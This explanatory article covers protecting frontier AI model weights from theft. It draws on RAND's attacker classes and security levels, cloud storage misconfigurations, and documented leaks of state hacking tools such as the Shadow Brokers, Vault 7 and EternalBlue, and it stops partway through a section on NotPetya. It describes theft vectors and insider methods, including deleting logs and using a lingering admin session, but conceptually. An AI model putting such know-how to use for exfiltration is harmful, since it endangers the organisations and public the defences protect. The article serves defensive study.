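# What leaked state hacking tools and cloud misconfigurations teach about securing frontier model weights

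## Exploits, cloud settings and model weights: what has to be guarded

Model weights are the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities. A company that trains a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, keeps those numbers in files. Anyone who copies the files and has enough computing power can run the model. Protecting weights is therefore largely an ordinary computer security problem of stopping other people from copying valuable files.

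Intelligence agencies have lost hacking tools they meant to keep secret, and companies have left sensitive data in rented online storage where strangers could access it. Leaks of frontier models provide much less evidence. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research nonprofit RAND, identifies one known case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. Most of what experience can teach about guarding weights therefore has to come from the older public failures.

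### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw. RAND's cases include electronic hotel locks made by Onity, which had a flaw (the vulnerability) that let a burglar with a homemade device (the exploit) get into dozens of rooms. Fixing the flaw required a new circuit board in every affected lock. Onity refused for months to pay for the boards, and many locks may have stayed vulnerable long after the flaw was widely known.

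The software counterpart of the new circuit board is a patch, an update that removes a vulnerability, but only from the machines that install it. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, though a patch had been available for more than two years. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware broke into systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified between 2010 and 2012.

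A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. The glossary entry *zero day attack* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines such an attack as one on a "previously unknown" vulnerability. The defender has no update to install and will find the intrusion harder to detect. RAND cites its own 2017 study, which found a median of five years between an exploit developer's discovery of a flaw and its detection by an outsider. Brokers have offered between $10,000 and $2.5 million for a single zero-day. Intelligence agencies stockpile zero-days because they can use one for years if they keep it secret. If the exploit leaks, anyone who obtains it can use it on every machine that still has the flaw.

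Some malicious software, called a worm, also spreads by itself. It runs on one computer, searches the network for others with the same vulnerability, and uses the exploit to copy itself onto each of them, where every copy repeats the process. Nobody has to open an attachment or choose a target. If each infected machine infects three more, the tenth round alone adds 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, machines. The growth slows as the worm runs out of unpatched computers, so each installed patch protects its own machine and also prevents the worm from using that machine to reach others.

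### Who may read a file in the cloud

Cloud storage is disk space on a provider's computers that customers reach over the internet. Providers differ in the details, but Amazon's S3, one of the best-documented services, is representative. It keeps each file as an "object" in a container called a "bucket". According to Amazon's guide *Access control in Amazon S3*, everything in a bucket is private by default, so only the account that created the bucket, and people or programs in that account with the necessary permission, can access it.

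When a service receives a request for a file, it has to establish who sent it. The sender can sign the request with a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves the right to access something. The service treats an unsigned request as anonymous and links a signed one to an identity, such as a user account or a role. A user account has long-term credentials. A role is a set of permissions that belongs to no particular person; AWS describes how a trusted person or program takes on the role and uses temporary credentials. A token is a string of characters that stands in for a login. The service accepts it from anyone who presents it, so a stolen token works for the thief until it expires or someone cancels it.

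The service then checks what the sender may do, using policies: short written rules that list who can do what to which files. An administrator can attach a policy to the bucket or to an identity. For requests within one account, AWS gives the order of decision:

- The service refuses every request by default.
- An explicit "allow" in a policy on either the bucket or the identity overrides that default.
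- Where the organization has set wider limits on top, those limits must permit the request too.
- An explicit "deny" anywhere beats every "allow".

Suppose an AI company stores a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, in a private bucket. When a researcher's program requests the file, the service denies the request because no rule mentions the program's role. An administrator adds a rule that allows the role to read the file, and the next request succeeds. A stranger's anonymous request still fails. But if the administrator, in a hurry, fills the rule's "who" field with the symbol that means everyone, the rule also allows the stranger's request, and the service sends them the checkpoint.

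This is a misconfiguration, meaning a setting that gives wider access than its owner intended. It doesn't require a software flaw. The storage service worked as its customer had configured it, so no vendor will issue a patch, and the exposure lasts until somebody notices. The rule also broke the principle of least privilege, which is that each person or program gets only the access its task needs.

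AWS warns customers against that symbol, and since April 2023 it has blocked public access to new buckets by default. In its security recommendation *ACCT.08*, AWS advises owners of older buckets to turn on the block themselves.

Security gaps arise partly because the cloud provider and the customer split responsibility. The provider secures the machines and keeps customers apart, while the customer decides who may read its data. NSA (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency, traces security gaps to customers who assume that the provider is handling something that is their own responsibility. The agency's earlier *Mitigating Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2020) called misconfiguration the most prevalent cloud vulnerability, using the term for any weakness, and rated the skill needed to exploit it as low. It rated flaws that would let one customer break into another's systems as rare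 and hard to exploit.

### What weights are and what a copy can do

A neural network turns an input into an output through multiplication and addition, using a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs are good, and the company then copies the finished weights to the servers that run the model for users.

The size of the file is the number of weights times the storage each one takes, so a trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes. In 2024 RAND put frontier models in the range of terabytes, based on an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, and expected them to grow substantially. Two terabytes fit on one portable drive but take about four and a half hours to send over a connection that carries a gigabit per second. RAND counts this bulk as an advantage for the defender, because a transfer of that size is easier to spot or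 block. The model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, lacks this protection because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize.

People who use a frontier model normally have no access to its weights. They send text to the company's servers and get text back, and the company can check the account, screen the request and the answer, keep a log, and cut off a customer who seems to be planning harm. These safeguards are separate from the weights, so someone who runs a stolen copy on other computers avoids them, and the company can't see how the model is being used. The model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests is part of the weights, but whoever holds them can weaken it with further training.

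Running a stolen copy of a model costs far less than training one. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power to run a copy costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), while reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, a thief would also need the model's architecture, which they might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report on protecting the know-how behind the models, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that a stolen research idea is useful only to someone with the means to train a model on it, while a stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability".

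### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and pairs each class with a security level (SL) that should withstand it. The figures are rough upper limits for each class.

| Class | The attack | The matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited professional skill spends several days and up to $1,000. | SL1: the system can probably stop amateurs. |
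| 2 | One broadly capable professional spends several weeks and up to $10,000. | SL2: the system can probably stop most professionals who are looking for an easy opening. |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million, or an insider misuses legitimate access. | SL3: the system can probably stop crime syndicates and insiders. |
| 4 | A hundred specialists in hacking, espionage and physical operations spend a year and up to $10 million, with a state's resources behind them. | SL4: the system can probably stop most standard operations by leading state hacking organizations. |
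| 5 | A thousand people, with skills years ahead of public knowledge, spend years and up to $1 billion. | SL5: one could plausibly claim that the system stops most top-priority operations by the most capable states. |

The classes describe operations rather than attackers, so a low-priority attempt by a skilled hacker group belongs in class 2. RAND estimates that the top states can each mount more than a hundred class 4 operations a year, and it reserves class 5 for the few operations those states care about most.

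To build the scale, RAND first listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. It included a vector if it found evidence of successful real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. RAND interviewed 32 experts, according to its methods chapter, or 31, according to its conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the others came from government, the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats.

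The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with basic defences. RAND then placed each countermeasure at the lowest level where the matching attackers could realistically use the vector. Eight of the 38 vectors were rated as probably out of reach for classes 1 to 3 and within reach of states.

These scores are judgments, which RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. The experts agreed strongly on SL1 and SL2 but less on the higher levels, so the lower scores are much more reliable. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a class 5 operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both sets of definitions unchanged in July 2026, so RAND still uses them.

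### Why the two kinds of failure belong together

RAND's list of ways to steal model weights covers both technical exploits and administrators' mistakes. It includes flaws that the owner has not patched, exposed credentials, incorrect configuration, and extra copies of sensitive data that nobody guards as well as the original. RAND lists bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates separately rather than under a single entry for insiders, and notes that the danger from insiders runs through many of its categories. Its appendix illustrates the list with EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA reportedly discovered years before the public knew of it, the leak of CIA tools known as Vault 7, and cases of misconfigured databases and cloud storage.

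Leaked state hacking tools matter to the security of model weights for two reasons. The tools were secret digital files held by organizations that spend heavily on secrecy, so the leaks are evidence of how well such organizations protect secrets. The leaks also give an exploit that took a state's resources to find to attackers in the lower classes of RAND's scale, who could never have found it themselves, and a company that holds weights may then have to defend against them.

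Cloud mistakes matter because even unsophisticated attackers can exploit them. At a 2025 workshop, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate attacks on AI companies' research know-how, and they judged exposed credentials and misconfigurations feasible to exploit even for class 1 attackers. The rating only partly applies to weights, because a company can keep weights on a few central servers but can't do the same with ideas. Still, strong security in one place doesn't make up for a gap in another. In RAND's example, a system with otherwise comprehensive security can still lose its weights if a second, less secure copy exists.

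These cases are a biased sample because only thefts that someone discovered and made public can be studied, and skilled thieves try hard to prevent both. Two of the three misconfigurations that NSA cites came to light because researchers found the open data. An intruder who found it first would have had every reason to keep quiet. RAND reports that most intrusions by sophisticated groups last for years before anyone detects them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Public cases are therefore good evidence of the mistakes custodians commonly make, but they give only a minimum for how often capable states succeed.

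## How state hacking tools left the agencies that held them

US agencies and their contractors have lost hacking tools and other secrets in several documented ways. Employees took classified work home, a resentful developer copied an archive, a manager sold exploits to a Russian broker, and Chinese groups obtained tools that the NSA had probably used in an operation. The source of the most damaging leak, by a group that called itself the Shadow Brokers, remains unknown. These cases are all American, probably because US courts publish plea agreements and trial evidence that many other countries would keep secret. The court papers are reliable on who took what, but they often don't establish who else obtained it, because prosecutors have to prove only what they charge.

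### The Shadow Brokers and their unknown source

In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers appeared online, published some hacking tools as samples and offered the rest to the highest bidder. They said the tools belonged to the "Equation Group", security companies' name for a highly skilled hacking team that researchers generally believe was Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's hacking unit at the time. More releases followed, and the last large one, in April 2017, contained Windows exploits that other attackers soon used around the world.

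The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, divided the Shadow Brokers' material into four sets: tools for attacking routers (the devices that direct traffic through networks), tools for mail servers, tools for Windows, and the working files of an NSA analyst who was breaking into SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for payments. Timestamps in all four sets date from around 2013. Anyone can alter a timestamp, but the Windows tools' limited support for Windows 8, which Microsoft released in late 2012, suggests a similar date. Schneier (2017), in *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools*, put the presumed theft in 2012 or 2013 partly on that evidence. The Shadow Brokers said the Windows tools came from a 2013 "Ops Disk", according to *The EternalBlue Source Might Have Been Able to “Fish DOD with Dynamite”*, a post on the national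 security blog emptywheel.

If those dates are right, whoever took the files kept them for about three years before publishing any. Schneier used the delay to narrow down the suspects. He argued that a whistleblower would have published quickly and chosen documents with a political point, and that criminals would have used the exploits themselves. That left a state able to hack the NSA and willing to publish the results, and he could think of only Russia and China. He acknowledged a weakness in this argument, since a state gains more by keeping such tools secret, using them against others and recognizing NSA operations on its own networks. He called all of it speculation, and it depends heavily on guesses about motive.

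Schneier thought the router and mail-server tools looked like the contents of a staging server, a computer outside the NSA's own network where its hackers keep the tools they need for a job. The banking files seemed to come from an internal NSA computer connected to the internet. The Windows files lacked identifying information that the router and mail-server files had. He concluded that the stolen files almost certainly came from more than one source within the NSA, in which case no single explanation will cover all of them.

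In Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016), four people with direct knowledge of the FBI-led investigation said NSA officials had told investigators that an employee or contractor left the tools exposed on a remote computer about three years earlier. Investigators theorized that Russian hackers found them there. The person admitted the error soon after making it. The NSA then tuned its sensors to detect anyone else using the tools, saw no use against US or allied targets, and did not warn the companies whose products the tools attacked. Investigators had not ruled out that the person exposed the tools deliberately, or that several people had made similar mistakes.

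The Reuters account of how the tools got out is the most specific anyone has given, and its date of 2013 matches the files. But it relies on anonymous sources, and it came out almost seven months before the Windows tools appeared, so it may explain the early releases but not the later ones.

Others suspected an insider from the start. Dave Aitel, a former NSA research scientist, said in Business Insider's *Experts have two theories for how top secret NSA data was stolen* that the files did not look like the contents of a hacked outside server. In 2017 a journalist reported that investigators were looking at a former insider. But according to emptywheel's *Shadow Brokers and the “Second Source”*, the journalist said when asked that the government was still testing theories and had no specific person in mind. By 2019 Aitel was telling the Associated Press that "anything could be true".

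Abdollah and Tucker (2019), in *Mystery of NSA leak lingers as stolen document case winds up*, wrote that US authorities had never publicly linked anyone to the Shadow Brokers. The TechCrunch retrospective *Ghost hackers* (2026) reported no arrests or charges ten years after the group appeared. The NSA may know more than it has said. Schneier pointed out that its staff could identify the compromised servers from operational notes in the files, though they would still know only what the thieves could have taken from those servers.

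### Employees who took secrets home

Two people who appear in theories about the Shadow Brokers did remove classified material from the NSA, and courts convicted both of keeping it.

Harold Martin worked for at least seven private companies between 1993 and 2016, which assigned him as a contractor to several government agencies, the last of them the NSA. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, he admitted in his plea agreement that from the late 1990s until August 2016 he took classified papers and digital files from secure sites and kept them in his home and car. Abdollah and Tucker put the total at 50 terabytes. The material included personal details of government employees, Top Secret email chains and handwritten notes on the NSA's classified computer infrastructure, and agents found some of the documents in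 an unlocked shed. Martin pleaded guilty to one count of willful retention of national defence information, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in July 2019.

Investigators had reasons to suspect Martin of more. They alleged that a Twitter account they attributed to him sent a message asking for a meeting, with the words "shelf life, three weeks", hours before someone advertised stolen government records online. They also alleged that he would have had access to the classified information that appeared online. Politico reported that the message went to Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow security company, which told the US government. FBI agents raided Martin's house two weeks after the Shadow Brokers surfaced.

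However, prosecutors never charged Martin with disclosing anything, and the Shadow Brokers kept publishing while he was in custody. DW reported that the judge acknowledged at sentencing that there was no evidence Martin had intended to pass the material on. In 2017, Schneier raised the possibility that someone had stolen files from Martin without his knowledge, but no public evidence supports it.

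Nghia Pho worked closer to the tools, as a developer in TAO. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison*, he took Top Secret material home from 2010 to March 2015, on paper and in digital form, and kept it in several places in his house. The department described "massive troves" but did not say how much material he took. Pho pleaded guilty to willful retention, and in 2018 a judge sentenced him to 66 months in prison.

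Press reports in 2017 traced some of the Shadow Brokers' files to the home computer of an NSA developer who had been arrested in 2015 for taking hacking tools home. The developer ran Kaspersky software on that computer, and *The Russian Metadata in the Shadow Brokers Dump* (emptywheel, 2017) links the discovery of his NSA files to that software. Antivirus programs often send suspicious files to their maker for analysis, so a hacking tool can leave a home computer without anyone breaking in. Pho's unit and dates fit these reports, but the reports described a contractor and Pho was an NSA employee. The Justice Department's account of his sentence mentions neither Kaspersky nor the Shadow Brokers. An official told the Washington Post about a breach by a TAO employee, discovered in 2015, and said investigators did not think the employee had shared the material with another country. Schneier replied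 that "not thought to have" is weaker than proof that it never happened.

Both thefts did damage even without proof that an outsider had read the files. An agency that finds its secrets in someone's house often has to assume that others have seen them. Prosecutors in Martin's case said that such thefts can force the government to change or abandon national security programs. The US attorney said Pho's conduct had forced the NSA to abandon important initiatives, at great cost.

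Martin and Pho both had clearances, training in handling secrets and legitimate access to what they took, so neither had to defeat the agency's outer security. Martin's thefts went on for almost two decades and Pho's for about five years.

### A resentful developer at the CIA

On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which conducts the agency's hacking operations. It called the collection Vault 7 and by November had published 26 batches of files, the later ones under the name Vault 8. Prosecutors traced the leak to Joshua Schulte, a developer at the center from 2012 to 2016 who had for a time administered one of its servers.

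The US Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* gives the sequence, based on court documents and trial evidence:

- In March 2016, after disputes between Schulte and another developer, the center moved him to a different branch.
- In April he used his administrator powers to give himself control of a project he had lost in the move. The center noticed. Its leaders warned him and ordered the transfer of administrator rights from all developers to another division.
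- Before he lost those rights, Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on a server, and it stayed open. On April 20, after his colleagues had left the office, he used it to restore his rights, copy the center's tool archives from the backups, return the network to its previous state and delete hundreds of log files.
- He sent the files to WikiLeaks from his home computer, and on May 5 he wiped its drives.

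The CIA had therefore identified the right person and the right risk before the theft. It cancelled Schulte's permissions but did not end a session he had opened under them. In July 2022 a jury convicted him on eight counts for the theft and the leak. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years, but that sentence also covers contempt of court, false statements to the FBI and child sexual abuse images, so it is a poor guide to the sentence he would have received for the leak alone.

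The CIA's own investigation is more useful to other custodians. It became public in redacted form after excerpts served as evidence in the case and Senator Ron Wyden's office obtained them from the Justice Department in 2020. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) describes DevLAN, a development network that the center ran separately from the agency's main systems. Users shared administrator-level passwords. The center had not divided most of its sensitive tools into compartments open only to people who needed them. It had no effective controls on removable media such as thumb drives, and users could reach old data indefinitely. Nobody monitored what individual users did, and the servers lacked a robust audit record.

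DevLAN had nevertheless passed its certification and complied with every CIA requirement. Those requirements were weaker for "mission systems" such as DevLAN, where the CIA built its most dangerous software, than for the main network, which already had stronger safeguards. The Task Force blamed a culture that had for years put creativity and collaboration ahead of security, and a practice of letting each mission system's owners decide how to police themselves. An AI company could make the same mistake by securing the servers that run its finished model while holding its researchers' development systems to looser rules.

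The poor records made it impossible to measure the loss. In October 2017 the Task Force could say only that Schulte, whom it did not name, had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* (Schneier, 2020) recounts trial evidence that suggests he took about one terabyte, the amount he tried to confirm had transferred properly.

The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks' announcement, more than ten months after it happened. If the thief had worked for a foreign state and published nothing, the Task Force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss", and it said the same of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems. This is unusually direct support for treating the number of public cases as a minimum.

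The Task Force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, the part of the archive that held the final versions of all the tools. Its reasons were that the CIA had protected Gold better, that WikiLeaks had published material from elsewhere even though Gold contained newer and easier-to-use versions, and that the folder, at several terabytes, was harder to export. Frontier weights are files of about that size, but the case is weak evidence that size protects them. The Task Force could not separate the effect of size from the effect of better protection, and Martin was able to take 50 terabytes over a period of years.

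Assessments of the damage differ. The Justice Department wrote that the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and put its staff at risk, and a former deputy director called it a "digital Pearl Harbor" at the trial. Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) judged the leaks largely inconsequential because most of them were instruction manuals for old tools. Both assessments can be right, because manuals give criminals little to attack with but let foreign security services recognize the CIA's methods, which forces the CIA to replace its tools. The Task Force noted that the center had neglected to plan what to do if its tools became public.

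The Task Force also found that the CIA's medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence offices and its line managers each had only some of the information about an employee. Gaps in communication between them sometimes kept the agency from connecting the warning signs.

### A manager who sold exploits

Peter Williams had much more authority than Schulte. He was general manager of Trenchant, the division of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking and surveillance tools for the US government and its closest allies. According to Lawfare, he had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency and then for a company that became part of Trenchant.

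In October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* records his admission that he used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components. The department later specified that the thefts ran from April 2022 to August 2025. TechCrunch's *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools* reports, citing prosecutors, that he had "full access" to the secure networks and downloaded the tools onto a portable hard drive. A removable drive was again enough to take the tools out, five years after the CIA's Task Force finished its work.

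Williams sold the components to a Russian broker that TechCrunch identifies as Operation Zero. The broker advertises that it resells exploits to customers including the Russian government. Under written contracts, Williams was to receive a payment for each initial sale and further periodic payments for his continuing support. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received $1.3 million, or about $160,000 per component. He admitted that his employer lost $35 million.

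In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says that the Treasury and the State Department took action the same day against a Russian exploit broker and its operators. CyberScoop reports that the Treasury sanctioned the broker that had bought from Williams.

The Justice Department has not named the exploits, which makes their later use hard to trace. Some may be in Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit of 23 components. According to Help Net Security's *Coruna*, Google's researchers saw the kit used by a surveillance company's customer in February 2025, by a suspected Russian espionage group against visitors to Ukrainian websites in July, and by criminals on fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites in December. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that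 Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) relays speculation that Williams sold it.

The timing fits, since Williams was stealing components throughout the period before the Russian group appeared with the kit. But the two employees spoke anonymously, and nobody has publicly matched a Coruna component to one he stole. The kit could also have spread without him, because a customer had already used it on other people's phones.

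### Tools captured while in use

To use an exploit, an agency must send at least part of it to a computer that someone else controls. The attack usually crosses networks where the target, or a third party watching the target, may be recording traffic. Once inside, the attackers often install more software, which leaves traces in memory or on disk. A skilled defender who keeps those recordings and traces can work out which flaw the exploit uses and build a copy. The agency still has its original and may never learn that the copy exists.

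NSA staff knew that a target could discover one of their exploits and turn it on the United States. In its early years EternalBlue, the best known of the leaked Windows exploits, often crashed the computers it attacked, which could alert their owners. A former NSA employee told the Washington Post, in an interview that emptywheel quotes, that the entire Defense Department would have been vulnerable if a target had done this with EternalBlue. According to the Post, the department remained vulnerable until 2014.

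A company that runs a model only on its own servers does not take this risk with its weights. The nearest equivalent is installing the weights on a customer's or partner's machines.

Evidence that other states had captured NSA tools came from two security companies. *Buckeye*, published in 2019 by the American company Symantec, describes an espionage group of that name. Other researchers call the group APT3 or Gothic Panda and link it to China, though Symantec, following its usual practice, named no country. Symantec found that on March 31, 2016, Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with a variant of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group program that gives an intruder continuing hidden access to a computer. An hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Both attacks came before the Shadow Brokers appeared in August 2016 and released DoublePulsar in April 2017.

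Buckeye installed the program with its own tool, which exploited two Windows vulnerabilities that were both zero-days in 2016. Two of the exploits that the Shadow Brokers later released used one of these flaws. Symantec discovered the other and reported it to Microsoft, which patched it in March 2019.

Symantec could not establish how Buckeye had obtained the NSA-linked code. Buckeye's variant of DoublePulsar worked on newer versions of Windows than the one the Shadow Brokers published, so it probably did not come from the same collection. Buckeye also never used the control software that the Equation Group ran alongside its exploits, which suggests that it had obtained only a few pieces. Symantec thought Buckeye might have recorded an Equation Group attack in network traffic and built its own version from that. Buckeye could also have obtained the code from a poorly secured NSA server or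 a rogue insider, but the technical evidence supported those explanations less well.

Buckeye's early attacks also show the limits of the monitoring that Reuters described. The NSA decided not to warn manufacturers partly because it had not detected the tools being used against US or allied targets. Yet Buckeye's early attacks reached Belgium, a US ally, and Symantec's Eric Chien told CBS News that the group had used its NSA-linked tools for two years without anyone noticing. The NSA may have been watching for different tools, since the Reuters account concerned attacks on network equipment, not Windows. Even so, a lack of detections is weak evidence that nobody else has a copy.

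The second case shows more clearly what the copiers had. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), by two researchers at the Israeli company Check Point, examines an exploit that the American defence company Lockheed Martin caught and reported to Microsoft. Microsoft had attributed the exploit to APT31, another group that researchers link to China. The exploit, which Check Point named Jian, gives an intruder who is already on a Windows computer full control of it.

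Itkin and Cohen noticed that Jian collected many details about the version of Windows it was running on but used only three of them, which suggested that it had been built as part of a larger toolkit. They searched for other files with the same distinctive table of settings and found two, both among the Equation Group tools that the Shadow Brokers had published in April 2017. One, code-named EpMe, exploited the same flaw as Jian and dated from 2013 at the latest, while Jian contained code from October 2014. They concluded that APT31 had copied EpMe in 2014 and used the copy from at least 2015.

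The compilation dates come from the files, and a careful attacker could have falsified them, but the central finding does not depend on them. Lockheed Martin caught Jian in use before Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EpMe only the following month, so APT31 cannot have copied EpMe from the public release.

Itkin and Cohen also found strong evidence that APT31 had the exploit files themselves, in 32-bit and 64-bit versions. They assumed that Buckeye, by contrast, had worked from network traffic. Check Point's *Jian* lists three ways APT31 could have captured the files: during an NSA operation against a Chinese target, during an NSA operation on a third party's network that APT31 was also watching, or by breaking into the NSA's own attack infrastructure. Check Point had no evidence to decide between them. Lockheed Martin's involvement suggests that APT31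 may have used the copy against an American target.

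## From leak to worldwide attack: EternalBlue in 2017 and after

Buckeye and APT31 used their copies of NSA tools quietly, against a few chosen targets, but the Shadow Brokers published theirs for anyone to use. The Windows tools they released in April 2017 included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files and printers over a network. An attacker could use it to take control of another computer remotely, without a password and without anyone opening a file. That made it ideal for a worm, and within eleven weeks of the release two worms had used it to spread around the world.

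Microsoft had published a patch a month before the exploit came out.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch | Days after the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 14 | Microsoft publishes the patch. | 0 | |
| April 14 | The Shadow Brokers release EternalBlue. | 31 | 0 |
| April 21 | The first large wave of attacks begins. | 38 | 7 |
| May 12 | WannaCry begins to spread. | 59 | 28 |
| June 27 | NotPetya begins to spread. | 105 | 74 |

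### The warning to Microsoft

The timing of Microsoft's patches suggests that somebody warned the company before the leak. On the day of the release, Microsoft said that only reporters had contacted it about the published material, according to emptywheel's *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process* (2017). The company then announced in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) that it had already patched most of the exploits. The news site Ars Technica observed that the March updates did not name who had reported the flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2017).

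In May the Washington Post reported that the warning had come from the NSA. According to Dan Goodin's summary of the Post's account, *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, NSA officials learned that the Shadow Brokers had stolen the tool and privately told Microsoft about the flaw, which led to the March patch. Microsoft's earlier denial can still be accurate if the NSA described the flaw without mentioning the stolen files.

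It isn't clear how quickly the NSA acted. By emptywheel's count, the agency had at least 96 days before the release to warn Microsoft about these files. Still, the warning was an improvement on the episode Reuters described, in which the NSA learned that someone had exposed its tools and did not tell the manufacturers.

Goodin complained that the officials did not tell the public how severe the flaw was. Administrators saw another critical update and could not know that someone had stolen a working exploit for the flaw it fixed. But attackers would also have learned from a public warning which of that month's fixes to study.

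### Infections before WannaCry

EternalBlue got an attacker into a computer, and DoublePulsar, a backdoor from the same collection, let the attacker load other software onto it. DoublePulsar responded recognizably to a network query, so researchers could count infected machines by scanning the internet. SANS's *NewsBites* (2017), a newsletter from a security training organization, reported more than 200,000 infected computers in late April, while Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) gives more than 400,000, in about 150 countries, before WannaCry.

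Much of that gap may come from the dates. The Swiss firm BinaryEdge found 106,410 infected machines on April 21 and 183,107 on April 24, according to SC Media's *DoublePulsar malware spreading rapidly in the wild following Shadow Brokers dump*. Below0Day's *DoublePulsar Global Implants* (2017) cites a BinaryEdge count of more than 344,000 for April 26. If the growth continued, the count would have passed 400,000 well before May 12.

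On April 21, BinaryEdge found 106,410 DoublePulsar infections, but the security-testing company Below0Day found only 56,586 among 5.2 million machines that exposed the SMB file-sharing service to the internet. Scanners reach different machines and test for infection differently. DoublePulsar also ran only in memory, so restarting a computer removed it, and a running total of infections would exceed the count on any single day. *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure*, from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, describes about 100,000 infections at first and then a slow decline. Microsoft told reporters that it doubted the early figures.

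No single total is very reliable, but even Below0Day, whose counts were lower, found 30,626 infected machines on April 18, four days after the release.

The NSA was very unlikely to be behind these infections. SC Media relayed a report from the threat intelligence company SenseCy that members of criminal forums were sharing the leaked tools and posting tutorials taken from security researchers. Check Point recorded the first large wave of attacks on April 21 but did not know whether one attacker or several had caused it.

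### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Its makers combined it with EternalBlue so that it spread by itself. The attack began on Friday, May 12. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, reports that it reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) argues that the true number is in the millions, because many infected machines in one organization can share a single public internet address.

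Kryptos Logic had unusually good data on WannaCry because its systems received signals from the worm. Each copy tried to contact a particular web address before encrypting anything. At first the address did not exist, so the copies got no answer and carried on. On the evening of May 12 a researcher registered it, and new copies that got an answer stopped before encrypting anything. Kryptos Logic estimated that this "kill switch" prevented between 14 and 16 million infections and reinfections in a little over two weeks. That estimate includes repeat infections of the same machine, so it is not the number of computers saved.

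The audit office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service. It locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 were not counted as infected but reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution and gone back to pen and paper. WannaCry also infected 603 other organizations, including 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the total exceeded 19,000. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

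Officials told the auditors that no NHS organization had paid the ransom, and the health department did not know how much the disruption had cost. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, wrote that the attack "cost billions" worldwide, according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017).

Bossert blamed North Korea in December 2017. British officials had done so in October, and the Washington Post had reported in June that the NSA had reached the same conclusion, according to The Hill's *WH*. At a White House briefing that month, Bossert said that the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had seen the American analysis and agreed with it. He described the evidence as links to tools, working habits and infrastructure from earlier North Korean operations, and acknowledged that a "smoking gun" is hard to find. He did not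 publish the classified evidence, so outsiders can check the conclusion only against the technical evidence that private companies found.

### NotPetya

NotPetya began on June 27 in Ukraine, where attackers had hidden it in an update to widely used accounting software. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no practical way to recover their files by paying. It spread to other countries from the Ukrainian offices of international companies, through the companies' internal networks.

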